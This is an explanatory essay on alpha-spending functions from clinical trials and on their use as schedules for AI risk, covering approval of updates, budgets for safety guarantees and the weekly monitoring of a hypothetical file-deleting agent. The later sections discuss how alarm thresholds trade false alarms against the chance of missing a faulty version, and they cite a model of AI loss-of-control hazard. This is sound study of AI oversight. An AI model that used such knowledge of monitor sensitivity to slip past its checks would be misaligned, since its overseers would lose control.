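# Alpha-spending functions from clinical trials as schedules for AI risk over time

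## Why repeated checks need an error budget

An alpha-spending function is a schedule for using up a clinical trial's permitted rate of false positives. The trial's designers choose it before the first patient enrols, and it limits how much of that rate they may have used by each check of the data. The statisticians K. K. Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced the method in 1983, and it is now routine in drug trials. AI developers also test the same product repeatedly, before and after release, and since 2025 some researchers have used spending schedules to decide which updates to approve. A related proposal would cap the probability that an AI system causes serious harm during a stated period of service, and such a cap also needs a schedule.

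### A single test

Suppose half of all patients with some illness recover on the standard treatment, and a hospital wants to know whether a new drug changes that rate. It randomly assigns 100 patients to the new drug and 100 to the standard treatment. Even if the drug makes no difference, the two groups will rarely have exactly the same number of recoveries, so the hospital needs a rule for how large a gap counts as evidence that the drug has an effect.

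In a hypothesis test, researchers start by assuming the unwelcome or no-effect state, here "the drug makes no difference", which statisticians call the null hypothesis. They work out what gaps chance alone would produce under this assumption, and reject the null hypothesis if the gap they observe would be rare. By convention, "rare" usually means a probability below 5%. In this example, a gap of about 14 percentage points in either direction is large enough to reject the null hypothesis. Researchers often express the same test with a p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and reject when p is below 0.05.

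If the drug is useless and the researchers reject the null hypothesis anyway, they have made a Type I error, or false positive. The probability of this error when the null hypothesis is true is the Type I error rate, or alpha. With a 5% threshold, about one useless drug in twenty will appear to have an effect. The researchers can also miss a drug that works. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the drug has a real effect of a given size. If the new drug raises recovery from 50% to 70%, this trial has a power of about 83%. If it raises recovery only to 60%, power drops to about 29%, and the researchers will probably miss the effect.

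For a given number of patients, lowering alpha lowers power. If the hospital uses a 1% threshold, its power to detect the larger effect falls from 83% to about 62%, and it can recover the lost power only by enrolling more patients.

### Several looks at the same trial

The 5% figure holds for a single test at the planned end. Suppose the researchers also test after the first 50 patients in each group. If p is below 0.05, they stop and announce a result; otherwise they continue to 100 per group and test again. Statisticians call the early test an interim analysis, or a look. A useless drug has two chances to pass. It passes the first look in 5% of such trials, and fails the first but passes the second in about another 3%, so the true Type I error rate is about 8%.

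Stopping a trial at the first significant result raises the false positive rate. Early results vary widely, and in many of the trials that wrongly stop at the first look, later patients would have moved the difference between groups back towards zero, but they never enrol. A trial that shows no effect at the first look can still produce a false positive at the second.

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out the size of this effect for several kinds of data in 1969, but few clinicians could follow the mathematics. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson's two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with showing doctors that ten unadjusted looks raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, published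 a fuller set of figures for two treatments compared at equally spaced looks. The table below gives some of them. For comparison, its third column gives the rate for tests that share no data (1 − 0.95ⁿ for n tests).

| Number of tests, each at 5% | Chance of at least one false positive: repeated looks at one growing dataset | Chance of at least one false positive: separate tests on fresh data | Threshold per look that keeps the whole trial at 5% |
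|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% |

Repeated looks inflate the false positive rate more slowly than separate tests would, because each look includes all the patients from the one before, so the two usually agree. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and Pocock gives 37% for a hundred and 53% for a thousand. If an investigator can keep looking forever at a fixed threshold, a useless drug is certain to appear effective eventually. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a running total of random ups and downs, divided by its expected spread, will eventually cross any fixed line.

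This problem persists with modern methods. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with a yes-or-no outcome, twenty looks at the data and a target error rate of 2.5%. Uncorrected testing produced false positives in 13 to 15% of trials, five or six times the target. They also tested a Bayesian rule that stops the trial once the calculated probability that the treatment is better passes 97.5%. Without recalibration for the number of looks, its error rate was about 13.5%.

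The remedy is to treat 5% as a total for the whole trial and apply a stricter threshold at each look, as in the last column of the table. Pocock's rule of thumb is that someone who expects to look up to ten times should stop only for a result significant at the 1% level. His example is a real comparison of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, which enrolled patients from 1972 to 1974. He reworks it as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the third look, tumours had shrunk in nearly equal shares of patients, 18 of 40 on one combination and 17 of 36 on the other. By the fifth, the counts were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single test, but the threshold with five looks is 0.0158, so Pocock calls the apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

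A trial has an error budget in the sense that its designers fix a total error probability and divide it among the looks. Pocock's correction applies the same threshold at every look, while later designs save most of the budget for later looks or let the timing of the looks vary. The next section gives the formulas.

### Why trials look early, and who does the looking

The simplest way to avoid the inflation would be to analyse the results only once the last patient's are in, but most investigators don't wait. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

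Money and time explain part of this, since each further patient costs something and the trials in that survey typically needed more than four years to reach their target size, but the ethical reason is stronger. The lecture notes *Early Stopping* describe an extreme case in which the new treatment cures every patient and the old one cures half. Once the researchers are sure of that, it seems cruel to keep assigning people to the old treatment because the protocol calls for it. It also seems cruel to keep assigning people to a new treatment once the researchers are sure it does harm. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, trace the principle to the Greenberg Report, completed in 1967, under which a trial should run no longer than it needs to establish a benefit.

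Some trials stop early because a treatment works, and others because it does harm. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. At the sixth of seven planned checks, the test statistic for deaths was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped because the drugs it was testing were harmful, after less than a tenth of the events its designers expected had occurred. Many more patients would have taken those drugs if the investigators had waited for the planned end.

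An early look must meet a stricter threshold than a final one, and the number of looks is only one reason. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, note that test statistics are unstable early in a trial. DeMets and Lan also note that the first patients to enrol do not always resemble later ones.

The people who review a trial's interim results are usually not the people running it. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a data monitoring committee as a team of experts who review the accumulating results and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. United States regulations require a committee only for a narrow class of studies, but draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator, advises sponsors on when to appoint one (*Use of Data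 Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the FDA regards the committee as generally the only group that sees both safety and efficacy results, with the treatment groups identified, while a trial is under way. One reason for such secrecy, which Pocock gave in 1978, is that doctors who keep seeing interim results may change how they behave in the trial and so spoil its conclusion.

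A committee weighs the threshold alongside other considerations. In the beta-blocker trial, its members knew the drug worked over about three years, and they debated whether stopping would leave nobody able to say if it worked over five. They decided that the public needed the result. DeMets and Lan call the statistical boundary a useful guide in that decision, one factor among several.

### From trials to AI systems

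An AI developer who continually improves a product is in much the same position as the third column of the table describes. Suppose the developer compares each candidate version with the version in use, on fresh test data and at a 5% threshold, and adopts any candidate that passes. If twenty candidates in a row are no better than the versions they would replace, the developer has a 64% chance of adopting at least one of them. Unlike a clinical trial, a series of updates may continue indefinitely, and at a constant threshold the chance of a wrong approval keeps rising towards 100%.

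Probabilities also add up over time in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. These approaches aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the world model would cover how valve settings change pressure and temperature, the specification might set a pressure limit, and the verifier would have to prove that the system's control decisions keep the plant below that limit. If the world model leaves out a way the plant can fail, the guarantee does not cover that failure.

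A realistic world model includes chance events, such as parts breaking and sensors giving wrong readings, so a specification that forbade harm outright would be impossible to meet. One form of specification instead requires the probability of a specified harm over a stated period to stay below some number B.

Such a ceiling covers the whole period, but nobody can verify the whole period at once. The system will change, and so will the conditions in which it works, so a developer would have to renew the proof as time passes, with each renewal covering a slice of the period. Write b₁ for the probability of harm that the proof allows in the first slice, b₂ for the second, and so on up to bₙ. The probability of harm at some point in the period is then at most

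b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ,

whether or not the slices are independent of one another. The developer keeps the promise if that sum is no larger than B.

Small daily risks can easily exceed a yearly risk budget. If a proof limits the risk of harm to 0.1% a day, the daily limits sum to 36.5% over a year. If the days are independent and each carries the full 0.1%, the chance of harm within the year is about 31%. To keep the yearly risk within 1% using equal daily limits, the developer would need a limit of about 0.0027% a day.

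The yearly shares need not be equal. With a ceiling of 1% over ten years, the developer could allow 0.1% each year, 0.55% in the first year and 0.05% in each of the other nine, or 0.05% in each of the first nine years and 0.55% in the tenth. All three schedules add up to 1%, and the specification gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Trial statisticians have worked for decades on how to spread a fixed error allowance over time, and their schedules are attractive because rationing AI risk looks like a similar problem. But alpha measures the chance of a mistaken conclusion, while the risk budget B measures the chance of an actual injury or loss, so a schedule that suits one may not suit the other. Anyone who wants to ration AI risk must decide whether to spend most of the budget early in a system's deployment or save most of it for later. They must also decide what happens when the budget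 runs out. In a trial, statisticians spend the last of the alpha on the final analysis, and the trial then ends. An AI system may still have users who depend on it when its budget runs out, and its developer may have an improved version waiting for approval.

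## How Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and Lan-DeMets ration an error rate

To compare results across looks, statisticians use the z-statistic, which is the observed difference between the treatment groups divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, z averages zero and lands outside ±1.96 in 5% of single tests. In a trial with several looks, the designers replace 1.96 with a list of critical values, one per look, called a boundary. Investigators stop the trial and reject the null hypothesis the first time z reaches the value for that look. Many boundaries give a useless drug the same 5% chance of crossing at some point, but they differ in how much of that chance falls at the early looks.

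### Two boundaries for a fixed number of looks

Stuart Pocock thought it unethical to wait for a fixed sample size when patients enter a trial one after another, but testing after every patient was often impractical. As a compromise, in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977), he proposed dividing the patients into equal groups and testing all the accumulated data after each group, with the same critical value every time.

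O'Brien and Fleming, in *A multiple testing procedure for clinical trials* (1979), kept the equal groups but made early stopping much harder. At look k out of K, their critical value is

C × √(K/k),

where the constant C depends on the number of looks and equals 2.040 for five. The table compares the two boundaries for five looks at a two-sided 5% level. The nominal p-value is the ordinary p-value for that z, with no allowance for the other looks.

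| Look | Share of patients | Pocock: critical z | Pocock: nominal p | O'Brien-Fleming: critical z | O'Brien-Fleming: nominal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.281 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 0.0158 | 2.040 | 0.0414 |

*Lecture 4*, a set of University of Washington course slides on interim monitoring, lists the same critical values, but its p-values are one-sided and so half as large. The table in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* differs only in the last digits, and gives 0.0417 for the final O'Brien-Fleming look.

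Multiplying z by the square root of the fraction of data already collected gives the B-value, which behaves like a running total of the evidence. The O'Brien-Fleming rule stops a trial at the first look where the B-value reaches C. To stop a trial with only a fifth of the patients, the average benefit per patient must be five times as large as it would need to be at the end under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, and about 2.2 times as large under Pocock's.

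A cruder rule, from Haybittle in 1971, requires a z of about 3 at every interim look and the usual 1.96 at the end. It is easy to apply, but the University of Washington slides point out that the sudden drop can produce absurd results. Suppose z is 2.9 at the fourth of five looks, so the trial continues, and the last fifth of the patients then do slightly worse on the drug than on the placebo, with a z of −1 for that group alone. The overall z falls to about 2.15, which now counts as a success even though the evidence has weakened. This cannot happen with a constant threshold for the running total, because a total below the threshold cannot reach it by falling. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest one that rules out such a result.

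### The beta-blocker trial

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used the O'Brien-Fleming boundary before O'Brien and Fleming had published it. According to DeMets and Lan, the study team worked from an advance copy of the paper. The team chose this boundary partly because it would not require more patients than planned, and partly because it required extreme results to stop early.

The trial's monitoring board planned seven looks, for which C is 2.063, so the critical values were 5.46, 3.86, 3.15, 2.73, 2.44, 2.23 and 2.06. At the fifth look the statistic for deaths came close to 2.44 but did not reach it. At the sixth it was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23, and the trial stopped. That result would also have passed Pocock's critical value of 2.485 for seven looks, but under Haybittle's rule, which required 3, the trial would have continued.

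Critics later objected that the trial had not met the boundary's assumptions. The O'Brien-Fleming formula assumes that equal amounts of data arrive between looks, but the board met when its members were available, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. Simulations by DeMets and Gail found that this usually had only a small effect on the error rate. An extra meeting, whether between the fifth and sixth looks or a month after the sixth, would have posed a harder problem, because the formula was set up for seven looks and had no critical value for an eighth.

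### Solving for one look at a time

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this problem by fixing the rate of alpha spending in advance, but not the number or timing of the looks. The designers choose a function α*(t), where t is the information fraction, the share of the trial's planned information collected so far. The function rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. Its value at t is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the trial will have crossed its boundary by that point. An ordinary single test is the special case in which the function stays at 0 until the end and then jumps to α.

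At each look, a statistician works out how much new error the function allows and finds the critical value that uses exactly that amount. For the upper side of the boundary, the first two critical values c₁ and c₂ must satisfy

P(Z₁ ≥ c₁) = α*(t₁)

P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α*(t₂) − α*(t₁),

where both probabilities assume the null hypothesis. The second equation counts only trials that cross for the first time at the second look, because the others have already stopped.

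Suppose a trial has five equally spaced looks, allows 2.5% error on each side, and uses a spending function that imitates Pocock's boundary. The function allows an error of 0.0074 by the first look, which gives c₁ = 2.44, and 0.0131 by the second, an increase of 0.0057. A single test with an error rate of 0.0057 would have a critical value of 2.53. The correct c₂ is lower, at 2.43, because the second look includes all the data from the first, which gives the two z-statistics a correlation of √(t₁/t₂), or about 0.71. Roughly 0.75% of useless drugs would exceed 2.43 at the second look, but about a quarter of those have already crossed the boundary at the first and do not count again. A statistician who ignored the correlation would set c₂ too high and leave some of the permitted error unused.

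Later looks follow the same pattern, although the probabilities involve all the earlier looks and a computer has to calculate them by numerical integration. The equations don't depend on future looks, so the board can decide as it goes along how many looks to take and when.

The University of Washington's slides give the example of a trial that will end after 200 deaths and uses the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function. At the first look, after 58 deaths (t = 0.29), the upper-side error allowed is only 0.00003, and the critical value c₁ is 4.00. After 110 deaths (t = 0.55), the cumulative error allowed is 0.0025, and c₂ is 2.81. At the end, the full 0.025 is allowed, and the critical value is 1.97, barely above the 1.96 for a single test.

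Some real results would pass even the strictest of these. The slides also describe a trial of the drug AZT to keep pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of a planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had the virus, against 40 in the placebo group, and z was 4.03. With the same function, the critical value for a first look at that point would have been about 2.75.

### The formulas

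Lan and DeMets proposed two functions that statisticians still use as standards:

- Pocock type: α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2.

The second formula gives the chance, under the null hypothesis, that a continuously watched B-value touches a fixed height z by time t, which would stop the trial. The B-value then wanders at random, so once it touches z, it is equally likely to be above or below z at any later time. The chance of having touched z by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above z at time t. The height z is chosen so that the chance of touching it by t = 1 equals α.

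Pocock's boundary has no continuous version, because a z-statistic monitored continuously will eventually cross any fixed critical value. Lan and DeMets chose a logarithmic spending function because it is simple and its critical values are close to Pocock's. With five equally spaced looks, they fall from 2.44 to 2.39, while Pocock's stays at 2.41. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function gives 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the original boundary except at the first look. Lan and DeMets considered such early values very conservative and suggested capping them at about 3.5, which hardly changes the later ones.

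Sources differ on what α stands for in the O'Brien-Fleming formula. Lan and DeMets wrote it for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test at 5%, they put 0.025 into the formula for each side, so z is 2.24. DeMets and Lan's 1994 review gives the same formula next to a two-sided rule, which suggests using the full 0.05, so z is 1.96. The table shows both versions. The choice doesn't affect the Pocock-type formula, which is proportional to α.

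| Information fraction | Pocock type | O'Brien-Fleming type, 0.05 in the formula | O'Brien-Fleming type, 0.025 on each side, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.000015 |
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.0056 | 0.0031 |
| 0.75 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Pocock-type spending is front-loaded and uses 62% of a trial's error budget by the halfway point. The back-loaded O'Brien-Fleming type uses 11% or 6% by then, depending on the convention.

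Two families of functions let designers choose anything in between. The power family is α*(t) = αt^ρ. With ρ = 1 the trial spends evenly, and with ρ = 3 it behaves much like O'Brien-Fleming. The Hwang-Shih-DeCani family is

α*(t) = α(1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

According to *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the trial-design software gsDesign, γ = −4 resembles O'Brien-Fleming and γ = 1 resembles Pocock. With α = 0.05, these two settings have spent 0.0060 and 0.0311 by the halfway point, close to the 0.0056 and 0.0310 of the original formulas. The manual calls the choice between the two families somewhat arbitrary.

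Designers can also write their own spending function. The board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial spent half its allowed error rate evenly over the trial and kept the other half for the end.

### Measuring the information fraction

Information here is the inverse of the variance of the estimated treatment effect, so it grows as the estimate becomes more precise. In most trials it is proportional to the number of patients with results. Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach* gives the example of a trial with measurements on 400 of a planned 500 patients, so t is 0.8. In a trial that compares survival, information depends mainly on the number of deaths, and only a quarter of the expected deaths may have occurred halfway through the trial's planned years.

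The denominator of t is often a forecast. The designers of the arrhythmia trial expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. By April 1989 there had been 48, and the board now expected only 300 in total, so it put t at 0.16 instead of the 0.11 given by the original forecast. The critical values at 0.16 were ±2.97, and z was −3.22, in the direction of harm. (DeMets and Lan's figure of under a tenth of the expected events must rest on a different count.) A higher estimate of t allows more alpha spending and lowers the critical value, so an error in the forecast shifts the boundary.

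If nobody can forecast the total, statisticians can spend the error rate by calendar time instead. In DeMets and Lan's version, the elapsed share of the trial's planned duration determines how much error is available, while the actual data determine the correlation between looks. Either way, the method needs a planned end, and a developer who intends to keep updating an AI system indefinitely has none.

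### Changing the looks

The gsDesign manual gives an example of a trial that departs from its plan. The designers planned five looks, at about 176, 352, 529, 705 and 881 patients, with critical values of 3.25, 2.99, 2.69, 2.37 and 2.03. The first two took place on schedule. The third came late, at 575 patients, and its critical value fell from 2.69 to 2.59 because more of the error budget was available by then. The investigators skipped the fourth look and finished at 875 patients. The error they would have spent at the fourth look was still available at the last, so the final critical value fell from 2.03 to 2.01.

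Each extra look also uses some of the error that would otherwise have been available at the next, without changing the total. DeMets and Lan recommend planning two looks before the halfway point, to catch large early benefits or serious problems, and two or three evenly spaced looks after it.

The results must not influence this choice of timing, because the equations assume that the dates of the looks are unrelated to z. Suppose a board sees a z just below the critical value and calls its next meeting for the following week instead of six months later. The board gives itself another chance to catch a random peak before it fades, and the equations don't account for a date chosen for that reason.

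Changing the schedule of looks in response to the data usually does little damage. DeMets and Lan report that with either standard function, the overall error rate barely changes even if a board more than doubles the frequency of its looks after seeing a strong trend. They also cite work by Proschan and colleagues, who found that a board deliberately abusing the timing could double the error rate in the worst case. With the common functions, though, even deliberate timing did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident. Functions that rise steeply just after a look are more vulnerable, because a board that likes the current trend can wait briefly and then have much more error to spend. The designers must also choose the function before anyone sees the data. If a board could switch from back-loaded to front-loaded spending after a promising first look, its error rate would have no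 real limit.

### Continuing after a crossing

Boards sometimes let a trial continue after z has crossed the boundary. DeMets and Lan give the example of a drug that delays the onset of AIDS but seems to increase deaths, where the board would want to know more. Outcomes from patients who had already enrolled also keep arriving after a trial has formally stopped.

Once a trial's results cross the boundary, the investigators can in theory reject the null hypothesis whatever the later data look like. DeMets and Lan acknowledge that clinicians and even statisticians may feel uncomfortable with this. In practice, people expect the later results to remain reasonably convincing. That extra requirement can only reduce false positives, because it removes some rejections and adds none. It also reduces power, because the results for some effective drugs will cross the boundary and then fall back.

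Lan and colleagues therefore suggested recovering the error already spent. If the board overrules a crossing, the statistician treats the earlier critical values as infinite, so that no result could have crossed them, and recalculates the later ones, which become slightly easier to reach. In return, the investigators give up the right to claim success from the earlier crossing.

### What each shape costs

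For a given number of patients, a single test at the end has more power than any design with interim looks. A trial that allows early stopping therefore needs a larger maximum enrolment to keep the same power, and how much larger depends on how the design spreads its error rate over the looks. Slides from the University of Washington compare designs for a trial with four equally spaced looks, 90% power and a two-sided 5% level. They assume that the treatment raises a score by 5 points on average and that the score has a standard deviation of 14. The slides give the maximum sample sizes below, and the average sizes follow from each design's chance of stopping at each look.

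| Design | Maximum patients per group | Average if the drug works as assumed | Average if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 168 | about 128 | about 167 |
| Pocock type | 195 | about 115 | about 190 |

If the drug works as well as the designers assumed, the Pocock type saves about 13 patients per group on average compared with the O'Brien-Fleming type. But the sponsor must be ready to enrol 27 more, and will probably have to if the drug is useless. The O'Brien-Fleming type needs only three more patients per group than a trial that can't stop early.

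When the drug works, a Pocock-type trial is also much more likely to stop early than an O'Brien-Fleming-type trial. Its chance of stopping is about 27% at the first look and 58% by the second, compared with 0.3% and 26% for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

Early stopping also exaggerates the apparent benefit of a drug. The slides illustrate this with a trial that has one interim look, at the halfway point. If the first half of the data shows a very large effect, the investigators stop and report that figure. If not, they continue and report the average of both halves. They may therefore report a first half that is high by chance as it stands, but they average one that is low by chance with later data. Penn State adds that the bias grows the earlier a trial stops, so front-loaded spending makes it worse.

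Statisticians argued through the 1980s and 1990s about which shape was best. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, most came to favour conservative boundaries only in the late 1990s or early 2000s. Pocock now recommends against his own procedure. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found O'Brien-Fleming-type rules in about 61% of published group sequential trials.

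### Computing the best boundary

None of these functions is the solution to an optimisation problem. Lan and DeMets said in 1983 that they had not considered which function was optimal and hoped to return to the question. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) call spending functions heuristics and compute the critical values directly.

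The method starts by simulating about 2,000 trials in which the null hypothesis is true and about 2,000 in which the treatment has a specified effect. A solver then searches for the critical values that minimise the average sample size in the second set while keeping false positives in the first set within the limit. Designers can also set a minimum power. Earlier optimal designs required them to specify prior beliefs and put a number on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which medical researchers are reluctant to do.

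In the main simulation, with five looks, a maximum of 100 observations and a one-sided 5% level, the computed design needed 30.2 observations on average, compared with 33.1 for Pocock-type spending, 34.8 for even spending and 45.2 for O'Brien-Fleming-type spending. The computed design was also far more front-loaded than Pocock's. With three looks, it spent 0.0449 of the 0.05 at the first. Ham and colleagues conclude that front-loading is better for minimising the average sample size.

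That result depends heavily on the example. The simulated effect is half a standard deviation, which an ordinary single test could detect with 90% power using only about 35 observations. The first of three looks comes after 33, when the trial already has almost all the evidence it needs, so any error saved for the remaining 67 observations is largely wasted. Ham and colleagues also switched off the minimum for power in these comparisons, and their one-sided O'Brien-Fleming formula spends about 0.010 by the halfway point, where Lan and DeMets's spends 0.0056. A trial that can barely recruit enough patients is in a very different position, because if it misses the effect at the first look, it has little error left to spend when the evidence is strongest.

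The gain was smaller on real data. Ham and colleagues reanalysed a trial of pop-up alerts that prompted doctors to reconsider drugs that might harm the kidneys. Among patients taking a common type of stomach medicine, 27% of those whose doctors saw the alert had a bad outcome, compared with 31% of the rest. Across 2,000 random orderings of the patients, the computed design stopped after an average of 2,491 patients, about 7% fewer than the 2,666 for the O'Brien-Fleming type. This reduction is somewhat generous, because the researchers tuned the design to the effect found in the finished trial. The method also accounts only for sample size, not for the exaggerated estimates that come with early stopping.

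### Bayesian thresholds

Bayesian trials can have a spending shape that their designers didn't choose. The researchers start with a prior, their beliefs about the treatment before seeing data, and update it at each look. They usually stop when the probability that the treatment works passes a threshold that is the same at every look.

He and colleagues applied this rule to the design of HYPRESS, a German trial of whether hydrocortisone prevents septic shock in patients with severe sepsis. The original design used O'Brien-Fleming-type spending with three looks. In the Bayesian version, a threshold of 98.9% at all three looks kept the one-sided error rate at 2.5%, with spending almost identical to Pocock's. The chance of a false positive at the first look was 0.0103, compared with 0.0001 for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

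The resemblance arises because, with a neutral prior and a reasonable amount of data, the probability that the treatment works is close to one minus the one-sided p-value. A fixed threshold of 98.9% on that probability is therefore nearly the same as a fixed p-value threshold of 0.011, which is Pocock's one-sided threshold for three looks.

He and colleagues tested two ways of making the rule more conservative, in a version of the trial with five looks and up to 368 patients. With a fixed threshold of 99.2%, power was 80.1% and the trial needed 242 patients on average if the drug worked. One alternative was to use a stricter threshold of 99.82% before the halfway point and a looser one of 98.8% after it. This raised power to 83.4% and the average size to 256.

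The other alternative was to stop early only if the data so far showed that the trial would probably succeed at its planned end. This takes account of how much the remaining patients could still change the result. One such design required an 84.5% chance of eventual success to stop early and a 98.9% probability of benefit at the final analysis. Its power of 83.3% and average size of 221 patients were both better than those of the fixed threshold. Most designs of this kind spent error at a rate between those of O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock. He and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a Bayesian design plot the error it would spend at each look alongside the standard boundaries before committing to the trial.

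## Three things an AI schedule could spend

The spending function in a clinical trial divides up one probability, the chance of wrongly declaring that a treatment works. A developer releasing an AI system might want to ration three: the chance of approving a version that falls short of the required standard, the chance of shutting down a version that meets it, and the chance that the system does serious harm.

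### One release, three budgets

Suppose a company is releasing an AI agent that manages files on its customers' computers. The company most wants to avoid the agent permanently erasing a customer's records, and its standard limits the probability of this to 10⁻⁷ per task. It releases the agent in four stages over a year, with more users at each stage. Between stages, it revises the agent and tests the new version before release. It checks each released version weekly for signs of trouble.

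The table shows how the three probabilities add up if every version only just meets the standard and the company divides a 5% chance of a false approval evenly among its four tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm evenly among its 52 weekly checks.

| Stage | Weeks | Tasks | Chance of a false approval | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.25% | 0.38% | 0.01% |
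| 2 | 4 | 9,000 | 1.25% | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 8 | 90,000 | 1.25% | 0.77% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 36 | 900,000 | 1.25% | 3.46% | 9% |
| Whole year | 52 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The company could move false approvals and false alarms between stages by changing its thresholds, but not the harm in the last column, which accumulates with the number of tasks. Nine-tenths of the year's risk therefore falls in the last stage.

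A false approval happens when a version falls short of the standard and passes its test anyway. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, define the error precisely for AI systems that keep modifying themselves. Their framework compares each proposed change with the incumbent, the version currently in use, and the null hypothesis is that the change brings no improvement. Write Hₖ for the event that this is true of the k-th proposal, and Aₖ for the event that the proposal passes. A false approval is Hₖ and Aₖ together. Before each test, the tester sets a limit αₖ on the chance of passing a proposal that brings no improvement. If these limits add up to no more than δ, then

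P(at least one false approval) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The result holds even if earlier test outcomes influence which changes the system proposes next, as long as each test is still valid for a proposal chosen that way. This usually requires fresh data. The same argument applies to the file agent, with "this version wipes records more than once in ten million tasks" as the null hypothesis.

Each test uses up some of the error budget δ, whatever the result. Wu and colleagues require the tester to set αₖ aside before looking at any data, to count tests that fail or stop early, and never to restart the numbering. The tester therefore fully controls this budget and always knows how much is left, but usually can't tell whether a particular approval was false.

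A false alarm is also a Type I error, but the null hypothesis is now "this version meets the standard". Wiped records should be extremely rare, so the company instead counts how often a filter blocks the agent from deleting something it shouldn't. Suppose a version that just meets the standard averages ten blocked attempts a week in the last stage, and that the attempts occur independently. If the company halts the agent in any week with 16 or more, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and an 83% chance of at least one during the 36 weeks. Raising the threshold to 22 lowers the 36-week chance to about 2.5%, which is within that stage's allowance.

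The higher threshold also makes the monitor less sensitive. For a faulty version that makes twice as many attempts, the chance of detection in a given week falls from 84% to 36%. A limit on false alarms protects the company and its customers from needless shutdowns, but it does not limit the chance of leaving a dangerous version in service.

Each check uses up some of the false-alarm budget, and the company controls how much by setting the alarm threshold. The company can often find out whether an alarm was false by examining the version it halted.

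The harm budget B is the total probability the company accepts of wiping a customer's records during the year. Each task uses some of it, whether or not anyone is checking. The company would probably learn of a wiped record, but it can't observe the probability of one. A year without an incident is the most likely outcome whether the probability for the year was 10% or 0.1%.

### Setting alpha and reducing harm

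A statistician can halve a trial's alpha by raising the critical value, because alpha is a property of the decision rule. The probability of harm, however, depends on the AI system and the conditions in which people use it. If the company cuts the share of B planned for next month from 0.1% to 0.05%, the agent is no safer. To meet the new figure, the company has to give the agent fewer tasks, add safeguards, or restrict what it can do. Each change takes work or makes the product less valuable, and may reduce the risk by less than the company hoped.

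Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a mathematical model of this problem for the most advanced AI systems. The harm in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the rate at which the catastrophe would arrive if it had not happened yet, is

(h + k × pace of capability gains) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly hazard of operating the current model, k is the hazard of each unit of new capability, and S measures accumulated safety knowledge. Both h and k can change as capability grows. Increasing S by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

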